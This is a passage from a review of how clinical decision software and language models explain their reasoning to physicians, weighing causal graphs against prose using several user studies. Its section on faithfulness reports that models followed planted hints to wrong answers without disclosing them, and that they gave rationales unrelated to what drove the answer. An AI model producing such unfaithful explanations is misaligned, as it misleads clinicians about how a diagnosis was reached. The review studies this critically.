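In the invented network, the arrows from pneumonia and heart failure both point to breathlessness, so a physician can see the symptom's two possible causes without searching for them. But the drawing does not show that confirming heart failure makes pneumonia less likely. She can infer this only if she knows the rule for reasoning about two causes of the same effect.

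Larkin and Simon write that diagrams are "useful only to those who know the appropriate computational processes". They think this explains why students refuse to draw diagrams, as physics professors complain. A student who cannot draw conclusions from a diagram has little use for one. Similarly, a chess expert may see a clear path up the board where a beginner sees separate empty squares. The diagram must also be well designed, because diagrams do not automatically group the information a reader needs.

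Cheng, Lowe and Scaife note in *Diagrammatic Representations in Cognitive Science* that children and adults often understand simple-looking diagrams of arrows and boxes only superficially, even when the diagrams include pictures and text. The clinicians in Pavia who skipped the Bayesian network because they did not understand it may have had the same difficulty.

### Finding mistakes in arithmetic

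*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find mistakes in a language model's solutions to school arithmetic problems. The 125 participants were undergraduates at two US universities. Each saw ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each was correct and, if not, identified the wrong step. Nine of the ten contained a planted error.

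The standard text was a series of paragraphs. The interactive text showed one step at a time, with buttons for moving forwards and backwards. A third format presented the steps as lines of simplified computer code. The graph showed quantities as nodes and calculations as links between them, with some text underneath.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
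|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than standard text on both measures of accuracy, but they did not differ significantly from one another. In judging solutions, the graph led standard text by 12.1 points and interactive text led it by 7.1, so more than half of the improvement did not require a graph. Unlike the standard text, the interactive formats also kept the problem visible beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. The graph itself contributed at most the remaining five points, and that difference could be due to chance.

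The evidence on speed is weaker. The graph group was 6.8 seconds faster on average than the standard text group, but times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 41 seconds in both groups. No two formats differed significantly in speed. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall effect on time, but the test statistic is identical to those for accuracy and for finding the incorrect step, which is presumably a mistake.

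The high proportion of wrong solutions also makes the accuracy scores harder to interpret, since a participant who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. Asking participants to identify the wrong step guards against this kind of guessing, but each participant saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. In a hospital where the software is usually right, a format that made physicians more suspicious of all its output could do harm.

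### The same reasons as a map and as text

Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the graph. Their program, Graphionale, turns a language model's rationale into an argument map, in which each node is a statement and each link marks one statement as supporting or opposing another. The links represent reasons rather than causes, so the map is not a causal graph. Each node shows only a few key words, but the reader can hover over it to see the full statement and can open or close branches. The text version contained the same full statements under headings and bullet points, much like a typical chatbot answer.

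The researchers analysed answers from 204 people in the US, recruited through an online platform without selecting for medical training. Each participant saw either maps or text, and worked on either verbal or visual puzzles. In a verbal puzzle, participants might work out when someone could have visited a park from a list of what that person did that day. In the visual puzzles, they completed a pattern of shapes. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, read the rationale and then could change their answer. Five of the rationales supported a wrong answer.

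| Effect of the map compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong reasoning | 20 points lower on hard questions | No significant difference |
| Correcting the AI's error | 18 points higher on hard questions | 23 points lower |
| Rejecting correct reasoning | No significant difference | 19 points higher |
| Satisfaction | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Perceived effort | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |
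| Time per question | No difference | 28.2 seconds, against 36.7 for text |

The map made no difference on easy verbal puzzles. Across easy and hard verbal puzzles combined, it reduced acceptance of wrong reasoning by 14 points and increased error correction by 13. The ratings in the table also cover both difficulty levels. Each participant saw only four wrong rationales on hard questions, so a 20-point difference is slightly less than one question per person. The result is still important because physicians check a rationale mainly to find out whether it is wrong.

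Wang and colleagues argue that the map helped with verbal puzzles because its structure matches their logical steps, and hurt with visual puzzles because those require looking at the picture. Their check of the rationales supports this. When they had the model write rationales for wrong answers, the verbal ones were especially prone to drawing a false conclusion from sound evidence, and the visual ones to including false statements. A map draws attention to the links between statements, so it can expose a conclusion that does not follow, but the reader has to look at the picture to notice that a statement misdescribes it. A graph might similarly help a physician see that a diagnosis does not follow from the findings, but not that the software has misread an X-ray. The study did not test either of these.

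Maps reduced acceptance of wrong reasoning more among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, but also increased their rejection of correct reasoning more. The maps may have made these readers more suspicious in general as well as better at checking.

In both kinds of puzzle, participants gave higher satisfaction ratings to the format that led to worse decisions. One person who used maps for verbal puzzles noticed an error with the map's help, then liked the system less and stopped trusting the AI to give a correct answer. This mismatch between satisfaction and decision quality is a serious problem for the medical research, much of which asks clinicians only which explanation they prefer.

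### Turning a network's paths into sentences

The strongest practical argument for prose is that the reader doesn't have to learn a notation. Hennessy and colleagues cite the designers of BANTER, who argued that written explanations would let people use Bayesian networks effectively without knowing anything about them. Wang and colleagues cite a study of recommendation software in which people found graphs more usable than charts of feature importance, but text sometimes led to better understanding.

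Most programs that explain Bayesian networks in words fill gaps in fixed sentences. Hennessy and colleagues point out that these sentences are usually in the present tense, which can be confusing when the findings come from different times. For example, a patient may have had a fever yesterday and an echocardiogram this morning.

Sentences can tell readers which way the reasoning runs, which they would have to work out for themselves from a plain graph. The program by Sevilla and colleagues first selects factor arguments, which are chains of reasoning that lead from one or more findings to the target. It then writes a sentence for each step, using "causes" when the step follows the arrows from cause to effect and "is evidence that" when it goes in the opposite direction.

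The program also describes how much each step changes the odds, using the change in their logarithm:

| Change in the log-odds | Word |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | Certainly |
| 1 to 10 | Strongly |
| 0.5 to 1 | Moderately |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Weakly |
| Less than 0.1 | Tenuously |

These categories are very uneven. With natural logarithms, "strongly" covers any finding that multiplies the odds by between 2.7 and 22,000. The words also describe the change in odds rather than the resulting probability. If a finding triples the odds of a disease that has a 1% probability, the program would describe the disease as "strongly more likely", even though its probability rises to only about 3%. A physician who saw the sentence without the percentage could easily overestimate the risk.

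Explaining away needs a different kind of sentence, because the effect of one finding depends on another. Sevilla and colleagues use two contrasting sentences. The first begins with "Usually" and describes what the shared effect would suggest by itself, and the second begins with "Since" and describes how the other cause changes that conclusion. In their teaching network, one node is true if the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer. The program's explanation is that this node being true would usually point to lung cancer, and that the absence of tuberculosis makes lung cancer even more certain.

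The template works less well for the invented patient with breathlessness and heart failure. It would produce something like "Usually, if the patient is breathless, then the patient has pneumonia. Since the patient has heart failure, we cannot be more certain that the patient has pneumonia." The first sentence is false, because only 47.5% of breathless patients in the network have pneumonia. The second leaves out the point a physician needs, that heart failure could account for the breathlessness. The explanation would be worse if the program treated the two findings as independent, as it would with the tolerance of 0.5 mentioned earlier. The physician would then see a probability of 11.7% beside a statement that breathlessness makes pneumonia "moderately more likely", with no mention of heart failure.

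Sevilla and colleagues report that users found their explanations significantly more useful for understanding a network's reasoning than those of an existing method by Kyrimi and colleagues. Both methods explain in words, so the comparison provides no evidence about graphs. The explanations were about a medical subject, but the 25 participants had backgrounds in computer science and engineering, according to Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*.

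### Words and a drawing together

Babakov and colleagues then showed factor arguments, with a drawing of the network above the text, to 124 members of the public recruited online. Most had little experience of Bayesian networks. Participants read an introduction and took a short quiz. About 85% correctly said that information can travel against the arrows, but only 65% could pick out an example of a node. The introduction left out reasoning between two causes of the same effect because the researchers thought it might be too difficult, although the cases that followed included it.

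Each participant then considered one car accident. In one version, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated the prediction without an explanation, then saw two chains of reasoning, each drawn on the network and described in words.

The researchers analysed 88 responses after removing people who had rushed, given poor-quality answers or scored below four out of five on the quiz. Most of these participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it. However, everyone saw the explanation second and rated different statements before and after it, so the study did not measure change on a single scale. It also had no group that saw only the text or only the drawing.

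The comments are more useful for comparing the two formats. Some participants said the written explanation helped them most. Many valued the visual aids, though some found flowcharts overwhelming without more context. Several were confused because the text and the drawing seemed inconsistent. In the accident with anti-lock brakes, the text described one chain as "weakly" raising the likelihood of severe damage, while the drawing showed a jump from 12.8% to 55.3%. Both were correct, because the drawing showed the combined effect of all the facts, not just that chain. A display that uses both formats would need to update the drawing at each step of the text.

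### Physicians judge written arguments

Physicians can find a written explanation clear and still not consider it a good one. For *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments to assess ten real patients who had suddenly lost consciousness. A Bayesian network similar to the one in Liedeker and Cimiano's prototype chose among the same three diagnoses. For each patient, the physicians gave their own diagnosis and explanation, then rated three short written arguments:

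- The first named two features that made the diagnosis likely.
- The second described which features would have led to each of the other diagnoses.
- The third gave reasons for ruling out the other diagnoses.

The program filled in these sentences with individual features and did not describe paths through the network. The physicians rated the first argument the most comprehensible and plausible. They considered none of the three arguments very complete, and most would not use a similar explanation with a colleague.

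When the physicians wrote their own explanations, they most often said that the case was a typical example of the diagnosis. The next most common approach was to rule out the alternatives, followed by listing symptoms, and many explanations combined these approaches. Yet when the program ruled out alternatives, physicians gave its arguments low scores. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the predictions were. They also disliked seeing the same types of argument for every patient, however simple or difficult the case. A causal graph would not automatically solve either problem, and it does not directly show that a case is typical.

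Liedeker and colleagues also describe earlier work by Grando and colleagues (2013), who developed a program to explain unexpected responses to treatment and asked clinicians how it should present its explanations. In some situations, clinicians preferred text to graphs, and fewer explanations to more. This is rare evidence of clinicians comparing the two formats directly, but it only covers their preferences.

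### Charts with short summaries

A larger group of clinical experts preferred a picture combined with text, though the picture was a bar chart and not a network. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses transcripts of clinical interviews to predict whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. Twenty-eight experts, including psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants, rated how interpretable they found seven ways of presenting the SHAP values behind a prediction.

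| Format | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of individual words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words coloured by influence | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with a narrative | 4.32 |

The experts rated the symptom chart with a narrative highest, but only 0.07 points above a single sentence. Adding the narrative to the chart raised the rating by 0.61 points, while adding the chart to the narrative raised it by only 0.24, so the experts seem to have valued the narrative more than the chart. The largest difference was between two bar charts, where changing the bars from individual words to symptoms raised the rating by 1.53 points. Using concepts that clinicians recognise may matter more than choosing between a chart and text.

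The narratives also had the advantage of including a quotation from the patient and some of the surrounding conversation. But a second language model wrote them from the influential passages, so they could be unfaithful to what produced the prediction by including details that had no effect on it. The experts rated the formats in a ten-minute questionnaire, which did not test whether they could detect such details or a wrong prediction.

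### Radiologists and step-by-step text

The best evidence for prose based on physicians' actual decisions comes from a randomised trial in radiology. Radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with images. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from the language model GPT-4. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade press report, one of these three groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with short justifications, and the third saw a detailed step-by-step rationale for the recommended diagnosis. The researchers left in the model's errors, which would also appear in routine use.

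Radiologists who saw the step-by-step rationale were the most accurate. Those who saw short justifications had less to read but made less accurate diagnoses. LMU Klinikum (2026), a university hospital in Munich, reports that the rationale covered image features, clinical signs and reasons for excluding other diagnoses, which helped the radiologists compare the advice with their own knowledge. Prose can therefore be useful to physicians even when it is long.

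This result is consistent with the arithmetic study, in which step-by-step text did worst, because Zhou and colleagues compared that text with more interactive presentations of the same steps, whereas most of the radiologists' alternatives contained less reasoning. Nobody in the trial saw a graph, so a well-designed one might have worked better still. But the results for visual puzzles are a reason for caution, because a radiologist has to check an explanation against an image. If a rationale names a feature of the scan, she at least knows what to look for.

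The overall gain in accuracy also does not show whether the rationale helped radiologists reject GPT-4's mistakes or accept its correct advice more often. If the gain came mainly from accepting correct advice, the same format could increase over-reliance, the acceptance of AI advice when it is wrong.

### No timed comparison with physicians

No published study appears to have timed physicians as they checked the same reasoning in a causal graph and in prose. The Pavia times came from only two clinicians, and none of their three explanations was prose. Nyberg and colleagues compared verbal, visual and combined explanations of a Bayesian network, but with members of the public. The two studies of language-model rationales did not choose participants for medical training, and the links in their graphs stood for calculations or reasons. Neither study found that graphs significantly shortened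 the time people needed for arithmetic or verbal reasoning. On visual puzzles, graphs saved time, but people made worse decisions.

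## What the arrows mean, and when they mislead

A causal graph, a Bayesian network and a map of a language model's rationale can look alike, since all three consist of boxes joined by arrows. But the arrows mean different things, and a physician who mistakes one kind for another can reach a wrong conclusion even when the diagram is correct.

### Three meanings of an arrow

In a causal graph, "pneumonia → breathlessness" means that pneumonia makes patients breathless, so curing it should help them breathe. A physician can check this against what she knows about the disease.

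In a Bayesian network, an arrow represents a dependence in the model, which may not match a cause in the patient. In the sepsis example from Agard and colleagues, the arrow from fever to sepsis means only that the table for sepsis has separate entries for patients with and without a fever. Clinicians can check those entries against patient records, but the records give no reason to expect that lowering a fever with paracetamol would prevent sepsis.

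In a map of a rationale, "breathlessness → pneumonia" means that breathlessness was a stated reason for the language model's diagnosis of pneumonia. In a causal graph, the arrow points the other way, because pneumonia causes breathlessness. Both arrows can be right, since diagnosis usually works back from effects to causes. To check the arrow in the map, a physician has to judge whether breathlessness is a good reason to suspect pneumonia. She also needs to know whether it influenced the model's answer, which the map does not show.

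Labeling each arrow, for example as "causes" or "is a reason for", would prevent some of this confusion, but patient records alone may not be enough to determine the right label.

### The same probabilities with the arrow reversed

A network with just two variables, pneumonia and breathlessness, can store the figures for the 4,000 imaginary patients with the arrow pointing either way:

| | Pneumonia → breathlessness | Breathlessness → pneumonia |
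|---|---|---|
| Table for the parent | Pneumonia: 10% | Breathless: 15% |
| Table for the child, parent present | Breathless: 71.25% | Pneumonia: 47.5% |
| Table for the child, parent absent | Breathless: 8.75% | Pneumonia: 3.4% |
| Probability of having both | 10% × 71.25% = 7.125% | 15% × 47.5% = 7.125% |

The other three combinations also come out the same, because for any two variables

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B)

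Both networks therefore fit any set of records equally well and make the same predictions from the same findings. They differ only if someone reads them as causal graphs to predict what a treatment would do. Suppose a drug relieves breathlessness in every patient without affecting the infection. According to the first graph, 10% of patients still have pneumonia. According to the second, breathlessness causes pneumonia, so relieving it cuts the share of patients with pneumonia to 3.4%. Only an experiment or some knowledge of how the disease works can show that the second graph is wrong.

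A third variable sometimes reveals which way the arrows point. In the invented network, heart failure and pneumonia are independent, and both cause breathlessness. If both arrows pointed away from breathlessness instead, the best-fitting network would predict about 79 patients with both diseases, but the records contain 20, so the data rule out that graph.

Patient records alone cannot show which way the arrows in a chain point. Swallowing disorder → pneumonia → breathlessness fits the records as well as swallowing disorder ← pneumonia → breathlessness, in which pneumonia causes the swallowing disorder. A program that learns its graph from records may have to choose between such graphs arbitrarily, unless someone tells it which condition came first or which direction makes medical sense. An unrecorded common cause can also produce a dependence that looks like a direct arrow.

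### What readers still have to ask

Even an arrow that points in the right direction leaves out a lot of information. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) used causal graphs that researchers had already reviewed to study how people fill in what is missing. Their program, CoNS-Explorer, turns a list of facts about a graph into two kinds of text. The direct text names the variables and describes how each affects the next. The story presents the same facts as events involving a fictional character.

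In the first study, 240 adults completed an online survey in Chinese. Half read direct texts and half read stories of about the same length. Everyone saw the same graphs and numbers, so the survey compared two kinds of prose and did not compare graphs with prose. One scenario was about private tutoring and test scores, the other about interest rates and inflation. Participants needed no training in causal inference.

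The six questions covered three kinds of mistake, two questions for each. All three can occur in medicine, as the invented network shows:

- *Confounding.* Fever and breathlessness tend to occur together because pneumonia causes both. Someone might wrongly conclude that one causes the other.
- *Selecting on an outcome.* Among breathless patients, those with heart failure have pneumonia less often, which is explaining away. A researcher who studied only breathless patients might think heart failure protected against pneumonia.
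- *Controlling for a mediator.* A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Pneumonia is the mediator between a swallowing disorder and breathlessness. If a researcher compared only patients with the same pneumonia status, swallowing disorders would seem to have no effect on breathing.

Participants who read stories answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for those who read direct texts. In the planned analysis, stories multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.55, but this overall effect was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 7.10. A secondary analysis, which estimated the average effect across the whole group, gave 1.89 and was just significant (1.02 to 3.48). The questions were also too easy to separate the groups well, since 77% of participants got all six right.

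Stories helped most when readers had to decide whether to control for a mediator. In the tutoring scenario, tutoring affected how much pupils studied on their own, so holding self-study fixed removed part of tutoring's effect. In the secondary analysis, stories had an advantage of 9.1 percentage points on such questions. The planned type of model also favored stories, but its result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Deng and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that a story helps because it follows the chain of events in order. Stories also made readers feel more present in the situation (5.77 against 5.22 on a seven-point scale), but did not significantly change their trust or mental effort.

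The second study shows more about the graph itself. Another 24 people, all with at least an undergraduate education and little or no training in causal inference, did six tasks about rice farming, tutoring and supply chains. They could change variables in an interactive graph and open either text whenever they liked. The researchers watched them work and interviewed them.

All 24 participants used the graph, its values or the effects of changing something to orient themselves, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the tasks required them to change variables and watch the results. The graph's shortcomings are more useful to know about. Twenty people turned to the direct text to check whether an effect was positive or negative, under what conditions it held, or how one part of the graph worked. "I don't know whether this arrow has a positive or negative effect," one said. Seventeen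 mentioned competing paths or the need to hold other variables fixed. Stories helped mainly with unfamiliar subjects, and seven people found the characters or plot distracting.

Neither study recruited clinicians. A physician would already know the sign of many arrows in a medical graph, so plus and minus signs might help her less than they would have helped these participants. Competing paths are harder to interpret, even for someone who knows every link. But a control that holds other variables fixed can mislead. If a physician used it to fix a mediator such as pneumonia, she might conclude that a swallowing disorder was harmless. The display should show which paths the control has blocked.

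### Diagrams in familiar territory

Physicians also have their own causal beliefs, and a diagram can interfere with those beliefs. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, 1,718 people advised a new college student on how to avoid gaining weight. Some saw only the question, while others also saw the causes of weight gain, as text or as a diagram with plus and minus signs on the arrows.

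Without the extra information, 88.8% chose the correct answer, a healthy diet. With the text, 82.7% did, and with the diagram, 80.1%, but the difference between the two formats was not significant. In both groups, more people chose a half-hour walk every weekend (14.5%, up from 9.1%). The diagram showed physical activity as a cause, but the walk was less than the recommended amount. Some participants may have matched the word "walk" to an arrow without considering how much exercise the effect required.

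The second experiment was about managing type 2 diabetes, and the diagram helped people who did not have the disease. A later experiment included an added question about retirement savings.

| Question and participants | Correct without causal information | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, general public | 88.8% | 80.1% (diagram) |
| Diabetes, people without type 2 | 69.9% | 86.6% (diagram) |
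| Diabetes, people with type 2 | 61.5% | 50.0% (diagram) |
| Retirement savings, general public | 70.3% | 58.0% (diagram or text) |

Only 23 people in the second experiment had type 2 diabetes, and their drop was not significant. In the fourth experiment, which used a different diabetes question, people with the disease did significantly worse with causal information, but there were only 19 of them. The results for weight are much firmer because Zheng and colleagues repeated them with new participants. In that repeat, the diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident about the weight question from 83% to 70%. Among people without diabetes, it raised the share who were very confident about the diabetes question from 42% to 69%.

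The participants could read the diagrams, since they answered about 80% of questions about invented machines, robots and aliens correctly with either format. They did better with diagrams when causes had overlapping effects (81.1% against 69.4% with text), and better with text when the structure was a simple chain (78.6% against 70.2% with diagrams). This supports the idea that graphs are most useful for branching reasoning, at least for lay readers with no relevant knowledge that could interfere.

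The researchers suspect that people struggled to combine a diagram with their existing beliefs. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) looked for this directly by asking 337 people to explain their choices. Accuracy was again highest with no causal information (61.6%, against 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram). Among people who read the text, those who said it partly matched their beliefs did worse, while those who said it did not match at all did better. Among people who saw the diagram, those who relied on it entirely did better.

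Physicians would often only partly agree with a causal graph, because any graph simple enough to read at the bedside leaves out things they know. That is a reason to test causal graphs on physicians, but these experiments can't show how such a test would turn out. "Experience" here meant having a disease or making investments, which is very different from clinical training. The researchers also decided which answers were correct, and an expert might disagree. In one question from the 2025 study, a man at risk of diabetes has high blood pressure, and the correct answer is to take medication for it. A physician could object that high blood pressure may accompany the risk without causing it, and that some blood pressure drugs raise blood sugar, but her answer would be marked wrong.

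Showing less may help. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, *Less is more*, an earlier study of familiar decisions, found that showing only the relevant causal paths could improve choices, while extra information made them worse. Highlighting those paths within the full model worked about as well as removing everything else, which supports the fading that Nyberg and colleagues use.

### Charts that suggest causes

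People also see causes in charts that have no arrows. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong and colleagues (2019) showed online participants the same correlated data as a bar chart, a line graph, a scatter plot or plain text. The topics ranged from plausible links, such as between eating breakfast and getting good grades, to implausible ones, such as between using Internet Explorer and murder rates. Participants wrote down their conclusions, then rated their agreement with a causal statement from 0 to 100.

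| Format | Average agreement with the causal statement | Wrote a causal conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 76.6 | 33.8% |
| Text | 71.3 | 39.0% |
| Line graph | 68.4 | 18.4% |
| Scatter plot | 67.3 | 20.6% |

Presenting the data as text therefore did not prevent people from inferring a cause. Both the bar chart and the text divided people into two groups and compared their averages. A second experiment, with 129 people and meaningless variable names, confirmed that grouping mattered. Agreement averaged 84.8 when charts sorted the data into two groups and 63.7 when they used sixteen. Both later experiments varied the marks separately from the grouping, and people gave bars lower causal ratings than dots or lines, so the bars themselves did not explain the effect. Some participants may have associated a pair of bars with a controlled experiment, which can establish a cause.

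The plausibility of the link had a far larger effect than the format. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (Borland, Wang and Gotz, 2024) points out that the illusion appeared with every type of chart, so designers cannot remove it by switching to another type.

Xiong and colleagues did not test causal graphs or ranked charts of a model's inputs, but their results suggest that ranked charts could mislead. A bar that shows "extra oxygen" raising a patient's predicted risk compares two averages, much like the charts people found most causal. A reader could wrongly conclude that the oxygen is harming the patient.

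What this means for experts is less clear. They know more about hidden common causes, but they also have firmer ideas about which links are plausible. The later paper *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) reports that existing beliefs can make people overestimate or underestimate a causal relationship in a chart. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, showed ambiguous scatter plots to 60 people online and ten in person. Participants tended to accept patterns that fitted their beliefs and add what they knew, but looked for reasons to discount patterns that did not fit, such as a missing variable or too little data.

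Those are good questions for a physician to ask about any causal claim, but she may ask them only about the arrows that surprise her. She would probably give less scrutiny to a false arrow that agreed with her training than to a true one that didn't.

### Whether the graph shows what produced the answer

Even if every arrow in a display is medically correct, the display could have little to do with how the software reached its answer. Faithfulness is a separate property from medical correctness. An explanation is faithful if it shows what produced the output.

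A Bayesian network has an advantage here because its graph is part of the model that calculates the probability, so the arrows a physician sees affect the answer. If a programmer removed the arrow from heart failure to breathlessness and refitted the tables, the estimate for the breathless patient with heart failure would rise from 11.7% to 47.5%. Simplification can weaken this advantage, for example when a program treats two interacting findings as independent and leaves out explaining away.

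A graph drawn from a language model's rationale, such as a Graphionale map, can be no more faithful than the rationale itself. Several recent studies have tested how faithful medical rationales are, mostly by changing something and checking whether the answer also changes.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and stated its reasoning step by step. The researchers then blanked out the part of the question behind each step, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

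Some of the other 90% of the steps may still have mattered, since removing one finding at a time misses findings that overlap, as it does in INSITE. The researchers also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and the average accuracy of all three models fell slightly when steps were missing.

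Their test with hints is more troubling. When the researchers added a line saying a wrong option was correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A physician reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen medical reasons for an answer the model had probably taken from it. A map of those reasons would also have omitted the hint. Afolabi and colleagues also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark that tested medical reasoning with seven kinds of hint. No model combined good performance with resistance to misleading hints and openness about using them.

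In a larger audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed medical facts in exam questions, for example by swapping "acute" for "chronic", reversing a negative or changing the patient's age. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, the model's reasoning still discussed the acute form and its answer stayed the same. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant wording of the rationale. Corrupting the stated reasoning also made almost no difference to accuracy.

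Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A rationale can be faithful without mentioning a detail that did not matter. The mountain sickness example is stronger evidence, because the rationale contradicted the question. The readable models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the rate varied from 26% to 96% between them. The 72.9% figure may not apply to the much larger systems that hospitals might use.

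A physician can't solve the problem by trusting rationales that lead to correct answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that in clinical decision support, correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones, and that repeated answers could agree even when the reasoning behind them differed. A well-written rationale is no better a guide, because a model could reach the right diagnosis by one route and then write the justification an expert would give. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models' reasoning with an expert panel's and found that scores for reasoning and diagnosis rose together (correlation 0.85). The study takes this as evidence against superficial pattern matching, but the correlation doesn't rule out justifications written after the fact. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language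 models* (2026) argues for this reason that checklists of what a rationale contains cannot measure faithfulness, and that researchers have to intervene and observe the effect.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper arguing that a model's step-by-step text, or chain of thought, can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint. For a display, the practical answer may be to test the links before drawing them. A program could change the fact in each box, rerun the model and fade the links that made no difference. This method would have the same problems as one-at-a-time removal and would need many runs for each patient, but the physician would at least see which stated reasons the answer was sensitive to.

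### A faithful graph that shares its makers' errors

A graph can faithfully show how a network calculates its answer, and the answer can still be wrong because the graph is wrong or incomplete. *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* (Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a network that predicts how long patients whose cancer has spread to the brain will survive after Gamma Knife treatment, which aims focused radiation at the tumours.

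A search program proposed the first version of the graph from patient data. A neurosurgeon then adjusted it to match clinical reality, and four other physicians confirmed it. The team filled in the probability tables from the records of about 1,390 patients and tested the network on another 350. Six neurosurgeons with 6 to 25 years' experience also predicted survival for those 350 patients without knowing the outcomes.

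| | Network | Six neurosurgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 8.96 months | 7.17 to 10.64 months |
| Root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight | 14.90 months | 12.95 to 14.36 months |

Uchiyama and colleagues describe the network's performance as within the range of the physicians'. This is true of its average error, although five of the six physicians did better. On the second measure, the network was worse than all six, and predicting the average survival for every patient would have given smaller errors. The physicians tended to predict too short a survival, while the network's errors were less one-sided. Both did badly on patients who lived unexpectedly long.

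The researchers attribute this shared failure to factors missing from current medical knowledge, and suggest adding variables such as molecular markers of the tumour. This is plausible but may be only part of the explanation. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a root mean square error of 10.84 months on data from the same cohort. The comparison is imperfect because the team tested the forest on different splits of the data, but it suggests that some of the network's error came from its structure, or from sorting survival times into broad bands, rather than from missing knowledge.

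The network ranked cancer outside the brain, control of the original tumour and the patient's general condition as the three strongest influences on survival. The researchers took the expert's agreement with this ranking as support for the model, but he had shaped the graph, so his agreement was not independent evidence. Other physicians with similar training could approve the same graph for the same reasons and all overlook the same missing variable. A physician who uses such a graph to check a prediction can notice an arrow that contradicts what she knows, but she needs patient outcomes to find an error that she shares with the people who built it.

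## Results first, reasoning on demand

A physician can notice a wrong arrow in the graph only if she looks at it, and on a busy shift she may read only a number and a few lines of text. A layered explanation suits this situation because it shows the result first and more detail on request. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure. For example, a print window shows a field for the number of copies and keeps the paper settings behind a button.

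Readers of causal graphs seem to like seeing results first and reasoning on demand. Of the 24 people who tried the program by Deng and colleagues, 21 wanted the information in layers. Deciding what belongs in the first layer and what should open the next one is harder.

### What each layer could hold

For the invented patient with breathlessness and confirmed heart failure, a display with three layers might look like this:

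| Layer | What the physician sees | When it opens |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pneumonia 11.7% (average patient: 10%). For: breathlessness. Against: heart failure, without which the estimate would be 47.5% | Always |
| Second | The graph pneumonia → breathlessness ← heart failure, and a sentence saying that heart failure can account for the breathlessness | When she asks why heart failure counts against pneumonia |
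| Third | The probability table for breathlessness, and the number of patients behind each entry | When she doubts a figure |

The first layer should contain whatever could change the decision. Here that includes the 47.5% figure, because it shows how much the estimate depends on one echocardiogram. Moving it to the second layer would make the screen tidier but hide the result most worth checking. The rest of the first layer can be brief, since most clinicians in the survey by Brown and colleagues wanted only the top few features.

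The second layer is probably the best place for a graph. By then the physician has a question that three nodes can answer, so she doesn't need to see a whole network the size of ALARM. The argument maps by Wang and colleagues also let readers open one branch at a time. Few physicians will want the third layer during a consultation, but it may be the only place where they could find an error in the tables.

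### Three levels for a trauma patient

The best-documented layered explanation of a medical Bayesian network comes from Kyrimi and colleagues. Their network for clotting disorders makes its prediction within the first ten minutes of hospital care. The program writes every level in words, by inserting variables and numbers into standard phrases. For one patient it produces the following:

| Level | Content |
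|---|---|
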